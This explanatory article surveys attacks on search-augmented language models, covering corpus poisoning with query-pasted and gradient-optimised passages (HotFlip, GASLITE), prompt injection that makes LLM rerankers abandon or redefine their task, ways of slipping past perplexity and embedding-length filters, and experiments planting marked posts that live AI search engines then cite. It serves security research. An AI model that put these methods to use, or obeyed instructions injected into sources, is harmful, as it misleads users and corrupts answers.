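# Retrieval-stage and generation-stage attacks on search-augmented language models

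## How search-augmented language models find and use sources

A search-augmented language model fetches documents from the web or another collection and uses them to write its answer. Examples include ChatGPT's web search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, and Amazon's assistant Rufus does something similar for shoppers. Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It gives the model access to facts newer or more specialised than those in its training data, and it gives readers sources to check. However, anyone who can write one of those sources can also influence the answer.

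Much of that influence is harmless, as when a manufacturer publishes an accurate specification sheet and the model repeats it. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of editing or publishing content so that AI answers cite, mention or recommend it, includes both honest work like this and deception. A page must pass several steps before it can affect an answer, and most pages don't pass them all.

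### One question, step by step

When someone asks for the "best noise-cancelling headphones under $200", the system can draw only on its corpus, the collection of documents it can retrieve. For a web engine, the corpus is an index that crawlers built in advance. Google tells website owners that its AI features can show a page only if the page is already in the search index and eligible to appear there with a snippet. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* similarly requires a site to allow OpenAI's crawler.

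**Query rewriting** turns the user's question, sometimes along with a location or saved preferences, into one or more search queries. In OpenAI's example, a question about the latest drugs that target CCR8 for cancer becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and ChatGPT may search again, more narrowly, after seeing the first results. Google calls its version query fan-out. For the headphones, one query might add the current year and another might name a brand that the user never mentioned. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) replayed 651 questions about home internet service through the engines' programming interfaces. ChatGPT wrote about four queries per question, and 28% of them named a brand the user had not. Its queries from two runs on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%. A seller who tunes a page to the exact wording of a popular question may therefore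 be targeting words the engine never searches for.

The retriever scores all documents in the corpus against each query and returns a short list. It can score them by shared words, similarity of meaning, or both.

Keyword scoring usually means a formula called BM25, which the *LGAI-EMBEDDING-Preview Technical Report* (2025) gives as

$$\text{score}(d,q)=\sum_i \text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f(q_i,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{\text{len}(d)}{\text{avglen}}\right)}$$

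Here f is the number of times the query word q_i occurs in document d. IDF is larger for words that few documents contain, so "noise-cancelling" counts for more than "best". The constants k₁ and b limit how much repetition and document length can raise the score. With k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75, the values in *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a word that occurs once on a page of average length contributes 1.0 times its IDF. Ten occurrences contribute about 2.2 times, and no amount of repetition contributes more than 2.5 times, so keyword stuffing helps less and less. A page that uses only "ANC" gets no score for "noise-cancelling".

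Embedding similarity addresses that last problem. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers. A model turns the query into one list and the document into another, and the score is their dot product, q · d = Σ qᵢdᵢ, which multiplies the numbers pairwise and adds up the results. A review of "over-ear headphones that silence a plane cabin" can score well without sharing many words with the query. The method also takes little computation at query time. As *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025) explains, the model encodes documents separately from queries, so an operator can process the whole collection beforehand and later look only for the nearest matches. Every edit an attacker makes to a page changes its embedding and may move it away from the queries it used to match. Chen and Koudas found that a page's rank on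 ChatGPT correlated more strongly with embedding similarity (0.20) than with BM25 (0.08). Both correlations are low, and most of the ordering depends on signals that outsiders cannot observe.

**Reranking.** The reranker reorders the short list by relevance. It reads the query and each document together, which is too slow for a whole collection but practical for a few dozen candidates. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) describes a common arrangement for scientific articles, which merges the keyword and embedding lists and then reranks the result. The usual merging rule gives a document a score of 1/(60 + rank) from each list and adds the two scores. A document ranked second on both lists scores 0.032, while one ranked first on one list and 200th on the other scores 0.020, so the rule favors documents that rank fairly well on both. Some systems use a general language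 model as the reranker, giving it the whole list and prompting it for a new order.

**Truncation** passes only the top few documents to the generator, the language model that reads them and writes the answer. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a product-search pipeline in which the retriever passes ten products to the reranker, the reranker passes its best five to the generator, and the generator recommends three. If the reranker places a pair of headphones sixth, the generator never receives their listing, however persuasive it is.

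**Generation and citation.** The generator produces the answer from a single input containing the question, the surviving sources and the operator's instructions. This creates a security risk because an instruction hidden in a source arrives in the same stream of text as the genuine ones. The order of the sources can also affect which ones a model cites. When Chen and Koudas showed eight real sources in eight different orders, the model behind ChatGPT cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such preference.

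The system then attaches links. In the replay, all 22,315 URLs that ChatGPT cited were among the pages its own search had returned. It consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first on its list, against 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. These figures describe a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and the consumer product may behave differently, but they suggest that low-ranked pages have little chance of being cited.

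### Two stages, three factors

A retrieval-stage attack changes which sources reach the generator, through indexing, retrieval or reranking. A generation-stage attack changes the answer the generator produces from the sources it receives. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes much the same distinction between attacks on the retriever, which raise a document's rank until it displaces authentic ones, and attacks on the generator, which pollute the material it reads. The pollution can be indirect prompt injection, an instruction placed in outside content and intended for a model to follow, or false evidence, untrue content that gives no instruction and passes for ordinary source material.

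For an attack that works through a page, the chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{reaches the generator} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted in the answer} \mid \text{read})$$

The three factors correspond to three yes-or-no indicators that Yin and colleagues record for each attacked document: whether it is retrieved, whether the reranker puts it in the generator's input, and whether the product appears in the response. Each can be yes only if the one before it is. The formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each factor is conditional on the previous step succeeding.

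An attack's overall success rate is the product of the rates at each step, so it cannot exceed the lowest of them. In an invented example, the retriever finds a doctored page about headphones half the time, the page reaches the generator in 30% of those cases, and the generator adopts the page's claim 80% of the time when it reads the page. The attack then succeeds 12% of the time. If the generator always adopted the claim, overall success would rise only to 15%, whereas doubling the 30% rate would raise it to 24%. A defender can likewise reduce overall success by lowering the rate at whichever step is easiest to control.

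The factors need to be measured together, though, because one edit to a page can raise the third and lower the first. Multiplying a retrieval rate from one experiment by an adoption rate from another therefore gives a number that doesn't correspond to any real attack. Many experiments measure only the last factor, using a frozen-context test that skips retrieval and puts the manipulated document straight into the generator's input. In an end-to-end test, the system must first retrieve the document and rank it highly enough for the generator to read it.

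Some attacks work at both the retrieval and generation stages. Text that echoes the user's likely question raises a page's similarity score and can also make the page look like a direct answer to the generator. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants passages in a corpus, needs passages that are both retrievable and able to direct the answer. One method that Yin and colleagues tested repeated the user's query several times in the product text, and the retriever ranked the text higher. A language-model reranker reads a page much as the generator does, so an instruction meant for the generator may also raise the page's rank.

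### Retrieved, cited, mentioned, recommended

"Adopted in the answer" does not specify what counts as a successful attack, and studies use different criteria. A page is retrieved when the engine's search returns it, and cited when the answer links to it. A product is mentioned when its name appears in the text, and recommended when the answer advises the user to choose it. One of these outcomes occurs without the others more often than one might expect.

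Search-augmented models often cite pages that have little influence on their answers. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, scored how deeply a cited page had shaped an answer, using how often and how early the answer refers to the page, how many paragraphs it touches and how much wording the two share. Across 602 prompts, Perplexity cited 16.35 sources per prompt with a mean score of 0.065, while ChatGPT cited 6.88 with a mean of 0.271. The score measures resemblance, so it cannot prove that the page caused the wording. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested cause more directly by planting markers in their posts. These were distinctive phrases and figures that were absent from AI answers and web searches before the posts were published. For one made-up product, 36% of answers cited a post and under 5%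 repeated a marker, counting only from the first day that a platform cited the posts. Counting citations alone would therefore greatly overstate how well the posts put the product's claims in front of shoppers.

Search engines built on language models also name brands that don't appear in any page they cite. Chen and Koudas found that this was true of 46% of ChatGPT's unprompted brand mentions. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) calls this "unmatched exposure". Some of these names may come from pages that the engine read but did not cite, but the model's memory clearly plays a part. At equal citation support, the odds that ChatGPT named a brand were 5.8 times higher if the model already associated it with the question. For this reason, Tannenbaum, who works for a company that tracks brand visibility in AI answers, adds a separate "prior" term to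 a similar stage formula. To attribute a mention to an attack, an experimenter therefore needs to know how often the product was mentioned before the attack.

A mention may also be unfavourable, as when an answer warns against a pair of headphones. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the generator for three product recommendations and counting the attack as successful only if the target is among them.

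Rates from different studies are also hard to compare because the same engine can behave very differently from one study to the next. ChatGPT cited 2.0 pages per answer in the 90-day collection by Chen and Koudas, 6.88 in the data of Zhang and colleagues and 12.6 in that of Liu and colleagues. Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers in Chen and Koudas's collection but cited sources on every question in Liu and colleagues' data. The studies used different questions on different dates, and Chen and Koudas used programming interfaces while Liu and colleagues used the consumer websites.

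### Who attacks, and with what access

The most obvious attacker is a seller that wants its own headphones on the list. It may hire an optimisation firm that has accounts, publishing channels and experience of what engines cite. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers advertising such services. A rival might want a competitor's product to disappear from the answer or to look unsafe. A propagandist wants answers on some public question to favour one side. Evidence on propaganda is harder to gather. Liu and colleagues, for example, excluded political content from their live experiments for ethical reasons.

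An attacker's access is a better guide to the danger than their motive. In the strongest position, an attacker can add passages at will to a private corpus, such as a company's internal documents or a customer-support database. Publishing on the open web requires much less access. The "minimal publisher" in Liu and colleagues registers accounts by hand and posts through the normal interface, with no access to any engine's index, model or ranking code. A commercial operator may also use aged accounts, coordinated posting and fake engagement. In the third position, the attacker controls one page that already ranks. Yin and colleagues model this case with an attacker who rewrites a single existing product text and leaves the rest of the corpus unchanged. Before any tampering, their targets ranked sixth or tenth after reranking, which is a considerable head start over a newly published page.

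Write access to a corpus is a stronger assumption than the ability to publish on the web, because it guarantees that the planted passage is in the collection. A new web page must first attract a crawler, pass spam filters and enter the index, then compete with everything else on the web for queries the engine composes afresh each time. These steps all belong to the first factor of the product. An experiment that inserts passages into a corpus can show what happens once they are there, but it gives little evidence about how likely a blog post is to get that far. The assumption is more realistic in some settings than in others. On a marketplace, every seller writes its own listing, so ordinary sellers already have write access to one document in the corpus.

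Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they require. Some use the model's internal weights to compute which words to insert, but a headphone seller does not have access to the weights of a commercial engine. Others only require the attacker to ask the engine questions, read its answers and revise the page.

Surveys cut the field along other lines as well. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) sorts attacks by objective, such as damage to accuracy, privacy or fairness, and sorts defences by pipeline stage. Xu and colleagues classify 135 studies with a scheme they call SLOT, for surface, layer, objective and target:

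- The surface is where the attacker first acts: poisoning knowledge before retrieval (S1), manipulating retrieval itself (S2), exploiting the retrieved context (S3) or extracting private content (S4). Four layers of defence (L1 to L4) mirror the surfaces.
- The objective is integrity, availability or confidentiality. Getting an engine to recommend the wrong headphones violates integrity; making it refuse to answer violates availability.
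- The target is either a fixed set of queries known to the attacker beforehand (T1) or an aggregate effect, such as steering whatever people may later ask about a brand (T2).

Of the 64 attack studies in the survey, 42 fall under S1, 16 under S4, five under S2 and one under S3. SLOT classifies each attack by its first point of entry, so Phantom and ConfusedPilot, which plant documents containing commands for the generator, count as S1 even though the commands take effect only when the generator reads them. The low S3 count therefore does not mean that researchers have neglected the generation stage.

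## Attacks on retrieval and ranking scores

A retriever scores a page's text against the query without checking whether the page is true or useful, so an attacker who finds high-scoring text can make their page outrank one that answers the question. Some methods of finding such text require only a guess at what people will type, but the strongest require the retriever's weights.

### Copying the query

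The simplest method is to paste the likely query into a passage. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested this on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million short web passages used in many retrieval experiments. They put a query at the start of a randomly chosen passage, added the passage to the collection and recorded where five embedding retrievers ranked it. With a retriever called BGE-base, one copy of the query brought the passage into the top five in 1.6% of cases, two copies in 28.5% and three in 42.9%. Scrambled words worked better than real prose as filler, raising the success rate for three copies to 74.6%. One possible reason is that a coherent passage has its own subject, which reduces the pasted query's effect on the embedding.

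An attacker can also add unrelated text to a relevant passage that already ranks highly. Tamber and Lin took the top-scoring passage for each query and appended a random, unrelated sentence. The altered passage reached the top five for between 54% and 84% of queries, depending on the retriever. A seller could exploit this by copying a good headphone review and adding an advertisement at the end. The attack worked even better with passages that GPT-4o wrote specifically to answer the query. With the unrelated sentence at the start, the retriever BGE-large ranked these passages first in about a third of cases, compared with 8.7% for passages from the collection.

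Pasting the query into a passage works best when the attacker knows the exact query, but search engines rewrite queries in ways that outsiders can't predict. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) took a malicious message and filled the rest of the passage with copies of a known query. The passage reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on which of nine retrievers they attacked. When they instead filled passages with sample queries about a subject and tested them on other queries about the same subject, the attack failed on every retriever except the Contriever models.

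### Choosing words by gradient

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to write a few passages that rank highly for thousands of queries the attacker has never seen. The attacker takes a sample of other queries and looks for the sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest average similarity to them.

Trying every sequence is hopeless. A 30-token passage drawn from a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens has about 10¹³⁵ possible versions, as Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, point out. Zhong and colleagues narrowed the search with a method from *HotFlip* (2017), which originally changed characters in a text to fool a classifier. An attacker with the retriever's weights can compute a gradient, which shows how the similarity score would respond to small changes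 in the numbers that represent each token. For a token tᵢ in passage a, the attacker then scores every possible replacement t′ by

$$e_{t'}^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_{t_i}}\,\text{sim}(q,a)$$

where e is a token's embedding and ∇ is the gradient. A single multiplication ranks the whole vocabulary. The ranking is only an estimate, because swapping a word is not a small change. Su and colleagues found that its first choice was the best swap just 9% of the time, though its top ten included the best swap 58% of the time. The attacker therefore takes the hundred or so most promising tokens, computes the true score for each, keeps the best one if it improves the passage and moves on to another randomly chosen position.

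Zhong and colleagues ran 5,000 such steps on passages of 50 tokens. To make several passages, they grouped the sample queries by embedding similarity and wrote one passage for each group. The attack succeeded on an unseen query if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, a single passage succeeded for 84.2% of queries against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled examples. Against DPR and ANCE, which were trained on pairs of questions and correct passages, one passage succeeded for at most 1% of queries. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the success rate was at least 50% for every retriever in the main test.

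The resulting passages are strings of unrelated words that would confuse readers without persuading them. Zhong and colleagues therefore also tested passages that began with a conspiracy slogan, optimising only the words after it. Against Contriever, the attack's success rate fell to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten.

The attack had no success against BM25, the keyword formula, even when Zhong and colleagues optimised passages for BM25 directly. A passage that repeats "what" to score well for one group of questions contains little else for a keyword retriever to match. Merging keyword and embedding results can therefore help stop the attack. Under the merging rule described earlier, a passage that ranks first by embedding and is absent from the keyword list scores 1/61, or 0.0164, so any document in the top 61 of both lists ranks above it. Pasted queries are harder to stop this way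 because they raise both scores.

Some published success rates also depend heavily on the size of the test collection. Su and colleagues improved on HotFlip by considering replacements at every position in the passage at once. One of their passages reached the top 20 for 80.9% of Natural Questions queries against ANCE, about 15 percentage points more than HotFlip in the same test, but they searched a sample of only 10,000 passages. When Zhong and colleagues tested one HotFlip passage against the same retriever in the full collection, its success rate was only 1.0%. The two experiments differ in other settings too, but a planted passage is more likely to rank highly among 10,000 passages than among 2.7 million.

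In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran Zhong and colleagues' code and largely confirmed their results. The main discrepancy was for a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, where one passage succeeded for 48.4% of queries instead of the reported 0.5%, a difference that may be due to a typo. They also cut the time needed to make a passage from four hours to 15 minutes. The attack was generally less effective against more recent retrievers, although it still worked against Dragon+, the most advanced one they tried, when they had its weights.

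The attack can also be run without sample queries, by targeting the average embedding of passages in the collection instead. On two small collections, planting passages equal to 0.01% of the total gave a top-20 success rate of over 80% against both versions of Contriever. The attack had little effect on DPR or Dragon+.

### GASLITE

Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, keeps the attacker's message as a fixed prefix and optimises a string of 100 tokens after it, called the trigger. Its objective is

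$$\max_{\text{trigger}}\;\left(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\right)\cdot E(\text{message}\oplus\text{trigger})$$

where Q is the attacker's sample of queries, E turns text into an embedding and ⊕ joins two pieces of text. The expression in brackets is the average embedding of the queries. A passage's average dot product with many queries equals its dot product with their average, so the attacker can aim at one vector however large the sample is. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas obtained their speed-up from the same fact.

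As an example with two-dimensional embeddings, suppose the targeted queries are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a genuine passage has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The average of the queries is (0.8, 0.4), and an attack vector of length 1 in that direction is (0.894, 0.447).

| Passage | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine passage | 0.800 | 0.960 |
| Attack vector, length 1 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
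| Attack vector, length 1.2, dot product | 1.073 | 1.073 |
| Attack vector, length 1.2, cosine similarity | 0.894 | 0.894 |

When its embedding vector has length 1 (the vector's magnitude, not the passage's word count), the attack passage scores higher than the genuine one on the first query and lower on the second. Making the vector 1.2 times longer multiplies both of its dot products by 1.2, which is enough for the attack passage to score higher on both queries. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, so the extra length doesn't change the score. Against a cosine retriever, the attacker could instead add a second passage aimed at the second query. GASLITE does this on a larger scale, using the same grouping of queries as Zhong and colleagues.

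The average of the query vectors is a poor target when the queries have little in common. For queries at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best single vector of length 1 scores only 0.707 on each. An attacker can therefore appear in searches on one subject much more easily than in every search.

In practice the attacker cannot choose a vector directly and has to find text that produces it. GASLITE searches much as HotFlip does, but it replaces several tokens in each round, averages the gradient over many slightly altered versions of the trigger, and discards token sequences that would change when converted to text and tokenised again. The last change matters because the attacker publishes text, and a retriever may split that text into different tokens from those the attacker optimised. Removing any one of these changes reduced success by 5% to 16%.

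Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the attack on MS MARCO at three levels of knowledge about the queries, which they call "knows all", "knows what" and "knows (almost) nothing".

| What the attacker knows | Passages added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | First place for all 50 test queries on all nine retrievers |
| Sample queries about one subject, such as Harry Potter | 10 (about 0.0001% of the collection) | Top ten for more than half of unseen queries on the subject, averaged over eight subjects, on six of nine retrievers |
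| 25,000 sample queries on all sorts of subjects | 100 (about 0.001%) | Top ten for 5% to 20% of unseen queries on most retrievers |

The middle row is closest to what a seller or propagandist would want. The attacker in that row has half of the collection's queries on the subject, which is a generous assumption, but queries written by a language model can replace them. Ben-Tov and Sharif also inserted the ideal vectors directly, without any text, to measure how much the attack could still improve. GASLITE was nearly as successful as these vectors, so a better search for words would add little unless the objective also changed.

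Five of the nine retrievers use cosine similarity (E5, MiniLM, GTR-T5, Arctic and one version of MPNet). The other four, Contriever, its fine-tuned version, ANCE and another MPNet, use the dot product and were generally more vulnerable. The worked example suggests why, and measurements of real embeddings support this explanation. In the query-free test by Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, attack passages for Contriever had embeddings about five times as long as those of normal passages (8.51 against 1.69). For Dragon+, which also uses the dot product but was more robust, the attack embeddings were only 8% longer (70.87 against 65.65). A dot product therefore lets an attacker raise a passage's score by lengthening its embedding, but the possible increase in length depends on the model, and nobody has yet established what limits it.

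Cosine retrievers also differ in how easy they are to attack. E5 was easier to attack than MiniLM, and its embeddings occupy a narrower region, so even two random texts look similar and a single vector can be close to many queries at once. Ben-Tov and Sharif present both this link between narrow embeddings and vulnerability and the dot-product pattern as correlations, and nine models are too few to separate the possible causes. Contriever is unusually vulnerable, and many earlier studies relied on it, so their figures probably overstate the danger to other retrievers.

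Retrievers built on large language models are also vulnerable. GASLITE reached the top ten for every known query on three newer retrievers, including Qwen3-Embedding and Stella, although Stella was slightly more resistant when the attacker knew only the subject. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) applied HotFlip to such retrievers and found that results varied widely with the retriever, the dataset and the number of planted passages. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimising text, ran a similar attack with GASLITE's Harry Potter queries and reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of unseen queries on two models.

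In the first of two case studies that took GASLITE closer to ordinary use, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and added ten passages about it to MS MARCO, along with 200 passages promoting its rivals. Ten copies of a plain advertisement never reached the top ten for unseen phone-shopping queries. With optimised triggers, the brand appeared in the top ten for 76.2% of these queries, about as often as the iPhone, which had some 115,000 passages mentioning it or its maker. The established brands appeared almost as often as before because a top ten has room for several brands, though a shorter list would increase competition between them.

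The second case study used OpenWebUI, a chat application that lets users load their own documents and uses MiniLM by default. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books and inserted the ten passages they had made for the MS MARCO test, without adapting them. The application cut the books into chunks, sometimes merging an attack passage with ordinary text. A planted passage still ranked among the top three results for 65% of 20 questions, compared with 5% for the message without a trigger. This made some of the answers hostile to Harry Potter. Anyone can download MiniLM's weights, so an attacker could prepare such passages in advance.

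Operators can filter out passages that look abnormal. One common filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text's wording improbable. Another removes passages with unusually long embeddings. Ben-Tov and Sharif made both filters as strict as possible without removing any genuine passages, and both caught ordinary GASLITE passages. They then tried three changes to the attack: adding fluency to the objective, choosing only words that a small language model considered likely, and cutting the trigger to ten tokens. Each preserved most of the attack's success against E5 after perplexity filtering. The length filter was harder to evade. A version of GASLITE that penalised long embeddings got through it on the fine-tuned Contriever, but reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries. Dot-product retrievers favour long embeddings, so an attacker who has to keep the embedding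 short loses that advantage.

### Attacking a retriever from outside

All of these optimised attacks assume access to the target retriever's weights. Passages that HotFlip optimises against one retriever almost never fool another, so an attacker can't rely on a public model to attack a private one. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas made passages for each of seven retrievers and tried them on the other six, and most of the success rates were 0.0%. Zhong and colleagues had already found rates below 0.5%, even between the two versions of Contriever. An attacker may do better by querying the target model directly, where its owner sells access to it. *TROPT* includes a method that needs only such access, and its developers know of no stronger corpus-poisoning attack tested on proprietary embedding models.

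Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, assumed an attacker with even less access, who cannot use the retriever or see the rest of the collection or the users' queries. They also changed the goal from promoting a document to hiding one. The attacker appends ten tokens to someone else's document, as a Wikipedia contributor or a Reddit commenter could, so that the retriever no longer finds it.

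The method starts by having a language model write several queries that the document might answer. Using a public model, it then alternates between changing the ten tokens to push the document's embedding away from the queries and rewording the queries to bring them back towards the document. The final tokens therefore have to work against a range of queries, including ones the attacker did not think of. The process takes about 23 seconds per document.

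Li, Cao and colleagues applied this to every correct document in four sets of questions, on economics, psychology, biology and robotics. Recall@25, the share of correct documents that appear among the first 25 results, fell by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points on six of seven retrievers. On the worst affected, based on Qwen1.5-7B, average recall dropped from 35.8% to 28.5%. The seventh, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, hardly changed. Using more than ten tokens made little difference. Adding a reranker can't recover documents the retriever missed.

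The same tokens worked on several retrievers, which is an advance over HotFlip, but the retrievers could still find most of the targeted documents they had found before the attack. Hiding a document may transfer between retrievers more easily than promoting one. Good retrievers all place texts on the same topic close together, so pushing a document out of its topic in one model will probably push it out in another. To promote a page about headphones, an attacker has to beat other pages about headphones, and models differ in how they order texts within a topic. Li, Cao and colleagues expect their method to be of little use for this kind of promotion. When they reversed it to promote an unrelated document, Recall@50 rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%.

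### Language models as rerankers and judges

The specialised rerankers that Tamber and Lin tested often gave high ranks to passages made up of a pasted question and irrelevant filler. MonoT5-large, for example, ranked a random passage with three copies of the query in the top five of 100 candidates in 57.1% of cases.

General-purpose language models have had more mixed results. Much of the evidence comes from relevance judges, models that researchers use to grade search results, usually from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). A judge makes the same kind of decision as a reranker, though it doesn't choose what a live engine shows. For *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) generated passages of 100 random words and inserted the query once into each. With a short, basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these nonsense passages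 the top grade. More detailed prompts reduced the errors, and the newer GPT-4o resisted well. GPT-4 had agreed with human judges about as well as human judges agree with one another, so an operator who checked only overall agreement would have missed the weakness.

Tamber and Lin confirmed that GPT-4o was almost immune to pasted queries, which never earned more than 0.2% of passages the top grade of 3. Putting a random sentence at the start of a relevant passage worked better. GPT-4o still gave 53.2% of these passages a 3 and 97.9% at least a 2. The grading scale allows a 2 for an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information", but the 3s are harder to justify because that grade requires the passage to be dedicated to the query. The passages did contain the answer, but a high grade also promotes the attacker's sentence. When the added sentence was potentially hateful, 41.4% of passages still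 got a 3.

A language model can also mistake text in a passage for an instruction. Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, tested two such attacks on models that rank passages by comparing them. The first tells the model to drop the ranking task and pick out whichever passage contains a certain marker. The second leaves the task in place but redefines relevance so that the marked passage counts as the most relevant. In the pairwise test, the attack succeeded if the model switched its preference from a highly relevant passage to a worse one. In the listwise test, the least relevant of four passages had to come first. These are some of the success rates on a standard set of queries from 2019:

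| Model | Pairwise, new task | Pairwise, new definition | Listwise, new task | Listwise, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 26.8% | 20.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.4% | 95.1% | 52.0% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98.0% | 100% | 59.3% | 99.9% |

Redefining relevance is the more practical attack, because it doesn't require the attacker to know whether the system compares pairs or whole lists. It also worked better on the larger Qwen model than on the smaller one, and Qian and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. This may be because more capable models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

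In the paper's own test on real web pages, the larger model was harder to manipulate. A model ranked the top ten Google results for each of ten queries, and the attack text was added to the end of the page ranked last. Across 11 ranking prompts, Llama-3-8B moved that page up by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places out of a possible nine, while Llama-3-70B moved it up by only 0.75 to 2.25. The sample is tiny, and full web pages contain much more text than the short passages in the main test, which may dilute the instruction. The results still suggest that success rates near 100% on short passages don't carry over directly to the web, and that a larger model is not always the easier target.

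Alaofi and colleagues also found that planted assertions of relevance had less effect than pasted queries, and that the assertions did not affect most of the large models tested when placed in random text. These assertions praised the passage without giving the model an order, and each model graded one passage at a time. Qian and colleagues instead gave explicit commands to a model that had to choose between passages. An instruction that makes the reranker favor a passage may also influence the answer, or may spoil it, so a high rank alone does not show that the whole attack succeeds.

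### What the scores leave out

The rankers in these experiments score text by its content alone. A web search engine can also use the links to a page, the site's reputation and the page's resemblance to known spam. GASLITE's objective includes none of these signals, and an attacker can't improve them by choosing better words. The invented phone brand reached the top ten with no links, customers or reviews because the test couldn't account for their absence. Chen and Koudas found a weak relationship between embedding similarity and rank on ChatGPT, so such signals could also affect rank there.

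A company's document store or support database may have no such signals. If it uses a public embedding model and accepts text from outsiders, the conditions are close to those in which GASLITE succeeded.

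## Publishing pages that live AI search will cite

An attacker with no access to an engine's index can still publish on websites the engine already cites. The attacker asks the engine many questions, notes which sites its answers link to, posts on those that accept new accounts, and waits for the engine to index the posts. The posts can read like ordinary articles, but they must get past the search company's spam rules.

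In March and April 2026, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University measured how well this works on ten engines: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services (Doubao, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao).

### Which sites the engines cite

The Fudan team put 120 questions to each engine, split evenly between product recommendations, technical documentation, news, and experience or opinion. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. Grok supplied 36% of the citations because it linked to an average of 52 pages per question, compared with 6.5 for Qwen.

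Some engines relied heavily on a few sites. Baidu's Wenxin took 70.8% of its citations from its 20 most cited domains, including a fifth from Baidu's own publishing platform, Baijiahao. DeepSeek took only 20.5% from its top 20, and ChatGPT's most cited domain, Wikipedia, accounted for 3.2%. ByteDance's Doubao took 25.9% of its citations from ByteDance sites, 13.5 times the share those sites received on other engines. On average, two engines shared only about seven of their 20 most cited domains, so an attacker who wants to reach several engines may have to post on several sites.

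On average, ordinary users could publish on 12.7 of each engine's top 20 domains. On 22 frequently cited sites, Liu and colleagues tried to open three accounts and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting, and 18 published posts within minutes or without visible review.

The most cited sites are not always easy to publish on. Reddit ranked first on both Google AI and Grok, but it required new users to earn reputation points, and its communities were strict about deleting posts. Toutiao required 1,000 followers to certify an account, and Yahoo accepted articles only from partner media. The figures also cover whole domains, so they don't show how many of the cited pages came from ordinary users. A cited YouTube video, for example, could be a broadcaster's or an amateur's.

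### Tracing a planted post

Liu and colleagues traced their posts with the markers described earlier. Before publishing anything about an invented topic, they asked all ten engines about it and calculated the share that gave a substantive answer, defined as one with at least one specific factual claim. The share had to be below 0.05, so a single substantive answer from the ten engines would have ruled the topic out. For topics that people already discussed online, they applied the same test to the markers.

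They then published 27 articles, one per topic on each of nine sites. The three topics were the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented engineering concept with an invented institute behind it; the real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers; and the made-up keyboard mentioned earlier. Eight of the ten engines cited posts on the invented concept within seven days. For each of the other two topics, only three engines did.

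| Topic | Engines that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Real debate about programmers | 3 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages cover only answers given from the day an engine first cited a post on that topic, and they exclude engines that never did. Of those 375 answers, 176 (47%) cited a post. All ten engines gave 1,004 answers over the full week, so the same 176 are 17.5% of the total. Markers appeared in 7.5% of the total. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which engines will cite a post should expect rates closer to these lower ones.

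Engines also differed in how they used the posts they cited. After it first cited the posts, Doubao repeated a marker in 65.7% of its answers about the invented concept. Perplexity cited the posts in 37.1% of its answers and never repeated a marker.

The weaker results for the programmer debate suggest that existing pages crowded out the planted ones. Liu and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because the three topics also differed in subject and in the kind of question asked.

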